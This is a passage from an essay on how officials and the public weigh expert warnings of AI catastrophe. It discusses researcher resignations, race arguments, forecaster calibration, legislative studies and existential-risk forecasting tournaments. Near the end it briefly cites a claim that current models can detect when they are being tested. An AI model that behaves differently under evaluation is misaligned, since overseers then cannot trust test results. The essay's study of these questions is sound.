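| 2 times | 1.5 | 14% |
| 10 times | 2.9 | 25% |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 30% |
| No non-believer would resign | 4 | 31% |

However great the sacrifice, the ratio never exceeds 4, the ratio for the belief itself. A sacrifice can remove a reader's doubts about the expert's sincerity, but it can't make the expert better at judging the risk. Resigning would be stronger evidence if the expert did so over something outsiders had not seen, such as an alarming test result, and then revealed it.

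### Hinton and Kokotajlo

Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and near the end of a very successful career, so he probably gave up little that he needed by leaving. The greater sacrifice may have been to his pride, since he said that part of him regretted his life's work. In return, he gained that freedom and a far larger audience than most retired scientists have. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, which makes it hard to attribute his departure to a grudge. His resignation is fair evidence that he was worried, but his willingness to disown some of his work is probably better evidence.

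Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked much more money. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company, and he expected to lose his OpenAI shares as a result. He said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' shares, but his refusal still shows that he valued the freedom to criticise the company very highly, because he expected the loss when he refused. Fear of catastrophe could explain this, but so could anger at the company or a dislike of secrecy. He also gained a reputation for integrity, which surely helped the forecasting group he later started.

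### Coxon and the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. On X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

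Coxon's strongest reply to the charge of marketing was that he had given up his shares by leaving. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees have to stay for six before their shares vest and are theirs to keep. Researchers who had earlier left other companies over safety, notably Google, had presumably waited until their shares vested. Coxon's first shares would have vested in early November, so if he had only wanted attention, he could have waited two months and had the shares as well. Anthropic went public on 18 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Nobody has published the value of what he gave up, but KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* predicts that many employees will become millionaires.

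Coxon also gained fame, which should be weighed against this cost. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes how a man with hardly any online presence became a face of AI safety within a week, with help from non-profits that have long warned of catastrophe. Some supporters of faster AI development called his exit part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that suits the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and asked friends and people in AI safety for advice afterwards. Even if he planned the publicity with others, he still gave up the shares.

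At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why he had kept his remaining shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from his answer, and he agreed that the shares were "blood money". After people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. Because the promise came after the ridicule, it is weaker evidence of conviction than his resignation. But the shares were a poor reason to doubt his warning, because an OpenAI shareholder would probably lose money if it led to strict regulation.

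Coxon says he is not a whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. This makes him a better witness to what his colleagues believe than to how large the risk is. Colleagues quickly supported his account of their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article changes this to "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that employees' concern rises with seniority.

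But Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" was too broad. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the same thread, in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

Others spoke out before Coxon or soon after. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later wrote that humanity might not survive the race to build machines much smarter than people. He and Coxon had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so their opinions may not be independent. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he feared nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly (RMF24, *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*). Paul Christiano,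 a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Most researchers at the AI companies did not resign. This is only weak evidence that they disagree with Coxon, since people rarely leave a well-paid job even when they have serious doubts. Hubinger, for example, shares Coxon's fear but stayed. Coxon said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he was right to leave, because he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research.

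### Why people who fear extinction go on building

Coxon's thread discussed why people at these companies are still building AI if they really believe it could kill everyone. In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction while pursuing the technology so aggressively. Anthropic's dealings with investors invite the same complaint. When the company filed for its share offering, the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric.

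The usual defence is that the technology will be built anyway, so someone careful should lead. Coxon attributes this view to Anthropic. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish account of his thread, he wrote that people there understand the danger but think nobody else would act responsibly. Some see this position as hypocrisy. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees it as a trap, because a company that stops alone leaves the lead to whoever worries least about the danger.

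The defence works only if joining the race lowers the overall risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company gets to superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the risk falls to about 16.7%. A person can believe that the technology is very dangerous and still have a good reason to help build it. But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that adds four percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to about 20.7%, and the careful company should have stayed out.

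The defence thus depends on whether the careful company reduces the danger by more than it adds to it by speeding up the race, and nobody has measured either effect. Coxon thinks that anyone who accepts the race needs extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, and that a private company shouldn't take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. The defence is coherent, but people would be likely to make it whether or not it was true. Any company can use it, since each can consider itself the most careful, and its staff have a financial incentive worth millions of dollars to think so.

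A better test of sincerity is how these people respond to rules that would bind all their competitors. If they keep building only because others would, they should welcome a rule that stops everyone. An executive who warns of extinction and then lobbies against such a rule should explain why, though the reason may be that the rule is badly designed.

Hypocrisy wouldn't make the warning false. A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer. The habit might make a patient wonder whether the doctor believes it, but the patient can look at the studies of smokers. There are no such studies of superintelligence, so readers rely more on what experts seem to believe, and they can reasonably give more weight to an expert's inconsistency about AI than to a doctor's about smoking.

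### Confidence and doubt

Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". According to International Business Times, he had earlier told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

These remarks are compatible, since Hinton can think that no good method exists for calculating the risk and still think that 10% is a more sensible guess than 0.001%. But if his doubts mean he would also have accepted 5% or 20% as not unreasonable, his answer supports taking precautions against a serious risk but not any policy that depends on the exact figure. He also seems to have been judging a number already in the news, so his answer shouldn't count as a fully separate estimate from Hubinger's.

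Such candour may make Hinton seem more honest, since someone trying to frighten people would be unlikely to call his own figure a guess. It may also make him seem less expert, because listeners might ask why they should consult him about something nobody knows how to estimate. It is unclear which effect is stronger for AI experts. *No harm in being self-corrective*, which did not concern AI, found that researchers seemed more trustworthy when they criticised their own work and said they would improve it. But this may not apply to an expert who admits that a question has no reliable answer, because that could suggest that expertise is of little use, whereas admitting a mistake shows that the expert checks their work.

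Other people who warn about AI sound much surer. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, asked whether he had any doubts that the current path leads to superintelligence, replied that it would happen unless people took deliberate steps to stop it. Klainerman objects to such certainty and calls it irresponsible to predict confidently that AI will soon kill everyone. Certainty may well impress an audience, but it also makes a forecaster's errors easier to identify.

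Suppose that in 2026 one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives to 2036, a reader who first thought each equally likely to be right will give the worried forecaster a 47% chance of being right, barely changed from 50%. If the worried forecaster had said 95%, the figure would be about 5%. Zvi makes a similar point in *AI #194* about predictions that AI will transform the world in 2027. If it doesn't, he writes, people who gave this a real chance should lose some credibility but should not be "discredited". He is right about the arithmetic, but it also means that forecasters who avoid high probabilities can go on warning for decades without ever being clearly wrong.

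Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes this a central objection. She said in the same CNN report that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them, if they are to avoid resembling religious arguments. Some of the warnings fit this criticism. When critics explain why AI could not easily obtain nuclear weapons, Nate Soares replies that a superintelligence wouldn't need ours because it could develop its own or something worse. Objections to a particular method therefore can't refute his prediction. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, calls such appeals "handwaving" and wants a chain of measurable evidence before anyone bases laws on them.

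Soares could reasonably reply that a beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. But the beginner can predict this because grandmasters have beaten many beginners, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence compete against humanity.

Khlaaf's objection is a good reason not to treat "10% within a decade" as a scientific result. It applies equally to the claim that the risk is nearly zero, because surviving for ten years would not prove that either. It is weaker against the narrower claims behind the warnings. Coxon says that today's models can detect when people are testing them, and that AI research carried out by AI could produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. Researchers can check the first claim now and will be able to check much of the second within about a year.

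## How policymakers weigh expert claims about AI risk

Most officials cannot check an argument about how training shapes an AI system's behaviour, so they too have to judge the people who make it. They are better placed to do this than most citizens. A committee can call Geoffrey Hinton to a hearing, put a sceptic's objections to him and ask who pays him, and a senator's staff can phone several professors before a vote.

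Grossmann's *When policymakers follow informed expertise* suggests that officials may be doing their best with limited knowledge and too much to do, in which case a small amount of trusted information can influence them. Many people therefore compete to supply it. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Democratic state lawmakers use a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" to compare notes on industry lobbying and share wording for bills. Meanwhile, political groups that want lighter regulation are spending record sums against state candidates who back tougher rules.

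An official who acts on an expert's word must defend that choice to opponents, journalists and voters. This gives officials a reason to prefer sources that are hard to attack, such as a national academy, over a lone researcher who may be a better judge of the risk. That preference can be reasonable, but a claim that is easier to defend is not necessarily more likely to be true.

Some officials now consult AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI on a par with experts and web searches. A staff member who gets a figure near 10% from a chatbot and then finds it in the AI Impacts survey may count two sources, though they are probably not independent.

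### Stories and expert information

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators to look at information about AI. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank e-mailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The message contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, background on the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy.

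Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had responded (an invented figure), about 13% would have responded to either of the other messages. Messages with an ethical theme worked as well as those with an economic one. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

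Engagement with a message doesn't show that a legislator believes it. She may open a fact sheet because she doubts it, and in many offices an aide reads the e-mail. Schiff and Schiff's own summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes the stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment didn't measure anyone's opinions. It also didn't test whether legislators trust experts, because the same think tank sent every message. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had heard a scientist warn that AI could cause human extinction.

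### Whom legislators say they listen to

Schiff and Schiff followed the e-mails with a survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 129 of 7,355 state legislators, about 2%, answered it. They ranked seven groups, including private companies, the federal government, the public, and "academic researchers and think tanks", by how important it was to listen to them on AI.

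On average, Democrats ranked academics second on AI policy in general, and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social questions and third on security and competitiveness. The parties differed most over companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Perhaps Republicans think first of companies' knowledge, while Democrats think first of what companies stand to gain.

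These rankings don't show which academics legislators would believe. Hinton and Yann LeCun are both professors, so a legislator could rank academics first and still believe either one. Nobody appears to have published a survey of which experts legislators trust on AI catastrophe, and why.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied hearings. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Insurers opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, no academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified in favour of a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, and more Republicans supported that one. Jacobson and colleagues think academics can help the parties agree. That is plausible, but the bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill concerned racial discrimination by private firms, an issue that already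 divided the parties. The facial recognition bill restrained police and schools, and met little organised opposition.

A 2019 Idaho bill opened to public inspection the algorithms that courts could use to help decide which defendants to release before trial. These algorithms threatened companies that insure bail, and the companies' trade association was central to drafting and amending the bill. Legislators who had opposed it became interested after a civil liberties lobbyist described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in Medicaid decisions, and the bill passed unanimously. The association's motives mattered less than they might have because legislators could see for themselves why a court shouldn't rely on a secret formula, but they can't judge a forecast of extinction this way.

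Local US officials became much more supportive of regulating AI between 2022 and 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 about a year later for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
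| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Hatz and colleagues point to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a likely cause, though they can't rule out others. The officials may also have heard expert warnings, since Hinton left Google in May 2023 and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared at the end of that month, while the second survey was under way. The results can't show how much either contributed. Across the two surveys, 52% of the officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. Many may therefore support regulation in principle but depend on others to tell them what it should contain.

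### How officials weigh evidence in other fields

None of the experiments in this section concerned AI. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021), American state and local policymakers read about needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. Some of them, chosen at random, also read a summary of what experts think, and they moved towards the experts' position even when it conflicted with their party's usual view. According to Gaines's *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians?*, those who had agreed least with the experts changed their answers most, though they also had the most room to change. For *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (2024), Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reran the original code and got nearly identical results, so the calculations appear to be sound.

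The quality of evidence seems to matter too. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which 232 elected local officials in the United States read about policies such as cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, from anecdotes or single small studies, barely changed it. Together with the e-mail experiment, this suggests that a story may get officials' attention without changing their minds, though the two experiments involved different topics and different officials.

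In both experiments, experts could point to studies of what happened where the policy had been tried. Researchers who warn of an AI catastrophe have no such studies, and they agree much less about the size of the risk than experts do about the safety of genetically modified food. A legislator who treats evidence sensibly might therefore respond less to warnings about AI. Researchers may be more persuasive if they explain how they reached their estimates. In an education experiment by Nakajima, policymakers updated their beliefs in response to research, but the effects were large and lasting only among those who also read a short explanation of how the researchers produced the evidence.

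Having to defend a view in public may make officials worse at weighing evidence. Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information they were given. If this holds for AI, a senator who must explain her position at a press conference may look for an expert who already agrees with her.

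Politicians' interest can also depend on who sends the information. In *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, Pereira, Giger and colleagues (2025) e-mailed local politicians in six countries to invite them to a climate webinar, and 5,298 opened the message. They randomly varied whether the invitation came from a climate scientist who had co-written a UN climate panel report or from a local councillor. Overall, the scientist's invitation drew more clicks, but it didn't make politicians more likely to follow a later link to a climate pledge. In the United States the councillor's invitation did better, mostly because of how Republicans responded. The count included clicks on a link to the sender's personal website, so part of the scientist's advantage may have been curiosity about the scientist.

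Politicians may also distrust a source without discounting what it tells them. In *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz asked about 300 Chilean politicians how credible a colleague like themselves would find various sources. On a seven-point scale, academics scored 5.9 and an association of private banks 3.6. The politicians then read short descriptions of three policies, and Cruz varied who argued against each. On average, they rated a housing policy 5.4 out of 10 when an interest group criticised it and 5.5 when an academic made the same criticism, a difference well within chance. Ratings of the other two policies did not differ significantly either.

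Cruz concludes that politicians' scepticism about interest groups doesn't reduce those groups' influence, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. Every participant read the criticism, so the experiment can't show that the criticism persuaded anyone. With roughly 150 people reading each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the source. Ratings of the nuclear and banking policies were about half a point lower when the criticism came from the more trusted source, as one would expect if trust mattered.

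### The International AI Safety Report

Policymakers can address doubts about individual experts by asking many of them to write a joint assessment. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, backed such a project, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, with about 100 contributors, and a second followed in February 2026.

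Yoshua Bengio and a team of writers draft the International AI Safety Report. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on the drafts, but the independent experts writing the report decide what goes in. Governments have more power over the UN climate panel, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line. That process is slow and lets governments weaken the wording, but it makes it awkward for them to dispute a sentence later. Governments can more easily dispute the AI report because they didn't approve its wording. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so governments that want different policies can use it.

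A survey such as the one by AI Impacts collects private answers from thousands of researchers, gives each answer the same weight and doesn't ask for evidence. The safety report's contributors, chosen by Bengio's team and governments, review published studies and discuss what these support. An official can follow their references and ask an adviser whether a particular study is any good. But because the contributors discuss the studies with each other, their opinions are no longer independent, and a hundred names on the report are weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgments.

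The contributors describe their disagreements in words rather than numbers. In the 2025 edition, they wrote that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. This description is honest, but a legislator can't learn from it how many experts hold each view or what probability "modest" means. Surveys give numbers, but the wording of a question can change them a great deal.

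The report is therefore most useful as evidence of expert consensus on narrower matters, such as what current systems can do and which safeguards have failed in tests. It doesn't establish a consensus on the probability of catastrophe. Critics can also point out that Bengio, its chair, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, and that a chair can influence emphasis without changing any facts. The advisory panel offers some protection against this, since its members come from governments with very different attitudes to AI.

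Smaller bodies have a similar aim. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) runs a forum where state legislators can learn about AI, with an advisory council of academics. CITP's *The State AI Policy Forum* promises "understanding rather than advocacy". This may be useful to legislators who suspect every briefing is a sales pitch, though the choice of academics could still introduce bias.

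### Disclosure rules

Officials can also require experts to disclose their interests. Under the US House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule, witnesses from outside government must submit a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, received in the previous three years and related to the hearing. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees.

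The House rule does not cover much of the financial interest that matters in the debate about AI. A professor who owns shares in an AI company but has no role there does not have to disclose them, and a safety researcher paid by a foundation concerned about extinction does not have to name the foundation. The rule mainly covers money from governments, while people seem to be more suspicious of private money.

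Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and the American public how conflicts of interest affected their trust in economics papers. On average, respondents valued a paper with a conflict less than half as much as one without. The discount was larger when the conflict involved a private body's interests. Barrios and colleagues also checked their estimates against the bias found in conflicted economics and medicine papers. Although the respondents weren't officials and the papers weren't about AI, the study suggests that listeners would use information about experts' conflicts if it were disclosed more fully. Whether politicians would use it is less clear, given the Chilean results.

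Rules for government advisers are stricter about financial holdings but often require less public disclosure. Many outside experts on federal advisory committees file financial reports that only ethics officers see. These reports can help stop someone from advising on a company they own, but they don't help the public decide how much to trust the advice.

### Standing and motives in political argument

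Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI companies should need licences for their most powerful systems. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming to Congress to plead for regulation. He was treating the request as more credible because it seemed to go against Altman's interests, although a licence can also protect an established company from new rivals. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI. He later said he had held a small indirect stake through investment funds. The stake was probably too small to matter, but the exchange shows how much a committee may depend on a witness's own account of his interests.

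Witness rules also don't cover the people who help write the questions. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, which funds much work on catastrophic AI risk, was financing fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms to extinction and to licensing rules that could favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to the foundation's leaders. Horizon denied pushing a policy agenda. Two months later Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were supporting another group of congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

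Both reports gave good reasons to ask what the fellows were working on. They showed who funded the fellows and who might benefit, which is evidence of an interest. To know whether there was bias, a reader would also need to see how a fellow had changed a bill or a briefing. Congress has few technical staff, so an office that turned away every fellow with an interested funder might know less about AI and depend more on lobbyists, who have interests too.

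In 2024, famous scientists disagreed about a California bill to require safety measures for the largest AI models. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how risky their use was. His stated reason didn't depend on the experts' credentials or motives. He then asked Li and other academics for advice, and in 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

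Anthropic had endorsed the California law. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that the company preferred a single federal standard, and that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

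The exemption, which anyone can check, is good evidence against the claim that the law was meant to crush small rivals, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic gains in other ways. The company already published safety plans, so the law changed little for it while requiring its large competitors to do the same. Sacks was open to a similar charge because he is a venture capitalist who needed an ethics waiver to advise on AI while holding investments in the field. Neither Anthropic's interests nor his determine whether powerful AI is dangerous.

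Politicians who fear AI also use both cues. In a 2025 interview with Gizmodo, Senator Bernie Sanders said that very knowledgeable people, including one he had talked to that day, feared humans would lose control of the technology. He also regularly argues that the billionaires building AI want more wealth and power. So he relies on the standing of scientists who warn about AI and attacks the motives of those building it, much as Sacks attacked the motives of a company that warned about it. Hinton's standing also helps explain why members of Congress wanted to hear from him when he briefed them in September 2026.

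Some politicians reject new rules without disputing what the scientists know. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Much of his case was that heavy regulation would hold back a valuable industry, though he also questioned the motives of large companies, warning that they may ask for safety rules that mainly protect themselves. President Trump also rejected calls for guardrails in September 2026. A president could believe that Hinton is sincere, expert and disinterested and still reject such calls, perhaps because he expects China to go ahead anyway. To answer him, a supporter of regulation would need evidence about what China would do, which an AI researcher's credentials can't provide.

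## Whether credibility cues track accuracy

Officials, journalists and voters judge experts by credibility cues. Most evidence on whether these cues track accuracy comes from politics, medicine and other fields outside AI. Researchers have begun to score forecasts about AI, but only on near-term matters such as test results.

### Credentials, fame and track record outside AI

The best-known test of political experts is reported in psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of possible outcomes, such as whether a ruling party would gain seats, lose them or stay where it was. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts. About 15% of the outcomes that experts called impossible or nearly so happened, and more than a quarter of those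 they called certain did not happen. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts.

Within this group, experts who had doctorates, long experience or specialist knowledge of the region concerned were hardly more accurate than the others, and those the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate. But the experts were much more accurate than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing.

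*Expert Status and Performance* (2011), by Mark Burgman and colleagues, reports a similar result in the life sciences. Experts predicted how well they and their colleagues would do on questions whose answers the researchers could check. They largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. Hardwig's patient, who asks several doctors to name the best cardiologist, relies on rankings of this kind.

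Anderson wanted the weight given to a speaker to rise most steeply across the highest levels of expertise. In these two studies, accuracy rose between novices and experts and then levelled off. Her advice concerned global warming, where the question was what a mature science had already established, so these findings don't refute it. But estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is much more like Tetlock's task than like reporting what climate science has established.

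Past accuracy is a better guide. In a forecasting tournament on world politics that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011, Mellers and colleagues put each year's top performers in elite teams of superforecasters. They stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, whereas scores due to luck would have slipped back towards the average. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' results in one year and the next at about 0.65. About 30% of superforecasters still dropped out of the top group each year.

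Mellers and colleagues credit this success partly to ability and partly to practice, motivation and good teams, so forecasters who do well in a tournament may not do as well in other settings.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which for yes-or-no events is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model in its sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. That is roughly the difference between giving 72% and 68% to whatever turns out to happen. The public did worse than the leading models. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so the comparison says little about how today's models would do.

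### Interest, independence and confidence outside AI

Medicine has the best evidence on interests. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions overall. If 60 in 100 of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 in 100 sponsored ones would.

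The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of study design, so a reader who examined only the methods would probably have missed the difference, which makes sponsorship a useful cue. But, like the comparison of cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites, the review couldn't show which conclusions were wrong. Companies may also sponsor studies of their more promising products, in which case some of the gap is not bias.

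In the best-known experiment on independence, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group average didn't become noticeably more accurate.

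Simon Farrell pointed out that social influence did tend to bring individual students in the same experiment closer to the truth. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found that group averages improved when everyone had about equal influence, because people with worse estimates revised them more. When one central person had most of the influence, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Opinion about AI risk is probably closer to the second case, since a few famous researchers reach nearly everyone. But all these experiments used questions with known answers, and people who are bad at estimating extinction risk may not realise it, so they may not revise their estimates more than others do.

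Confident forecasters deserve belief to the extent that they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American weather forecasters came close to this. Don Moore and colleagues (2017) report that participants in the geopolitical tournament also did well, with average confidence of 65.4% and accuracy of 63.3%.

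Tetlock's experts were much too confident. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own specialism. The weather forecasters had daily feedback, while Tetlock's experts could go years without anyone checking their predictions. Researchers who forecast an AI catastrophe get even less feedback, so their confidence is probably a poor guide to their accuracy.

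Some evidence also suggests that one sign of character, a readiness to change one's mind, tracks accuracy. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that geopolitical forecasters who revised their estimates often and in small steps were more accurate than those who revised rarely or in large jumps. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who give up money or a job for their beliefs forecast more accurately.

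### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The fullest test of experts against superforecasters on AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each mixed team read another team's forecasts and reasons. The institute paid participants for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

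The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. The AI row compares superforecasters with the AI experts only.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. Teams that argued for low estimates often pointed out how hard it would be to track down people on remote islands and in jungle villages. This is a reasonable argument about extinction but not about permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts surveys include and the tournament left out.

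Few participants changed their minds over four months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Their AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is, and expertise in AI can't justify that sense.

The two groups differed in more than their credentials. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. The gap between the groups' forecasts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about AI.

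The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what other participants will say and earn more for getting close. In an earlier experiment, this method produced short-range forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every extinction risk.

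This doesn't necessarily show that careful forecasters worry less, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. The method can also reward people for sharing the group's mistakes, since someone who correctly thinks everyone else is wrong gets no extra credit for being right.

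Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. They report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate counts against these participants. The difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years.

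### How the near-term forecasts turned out

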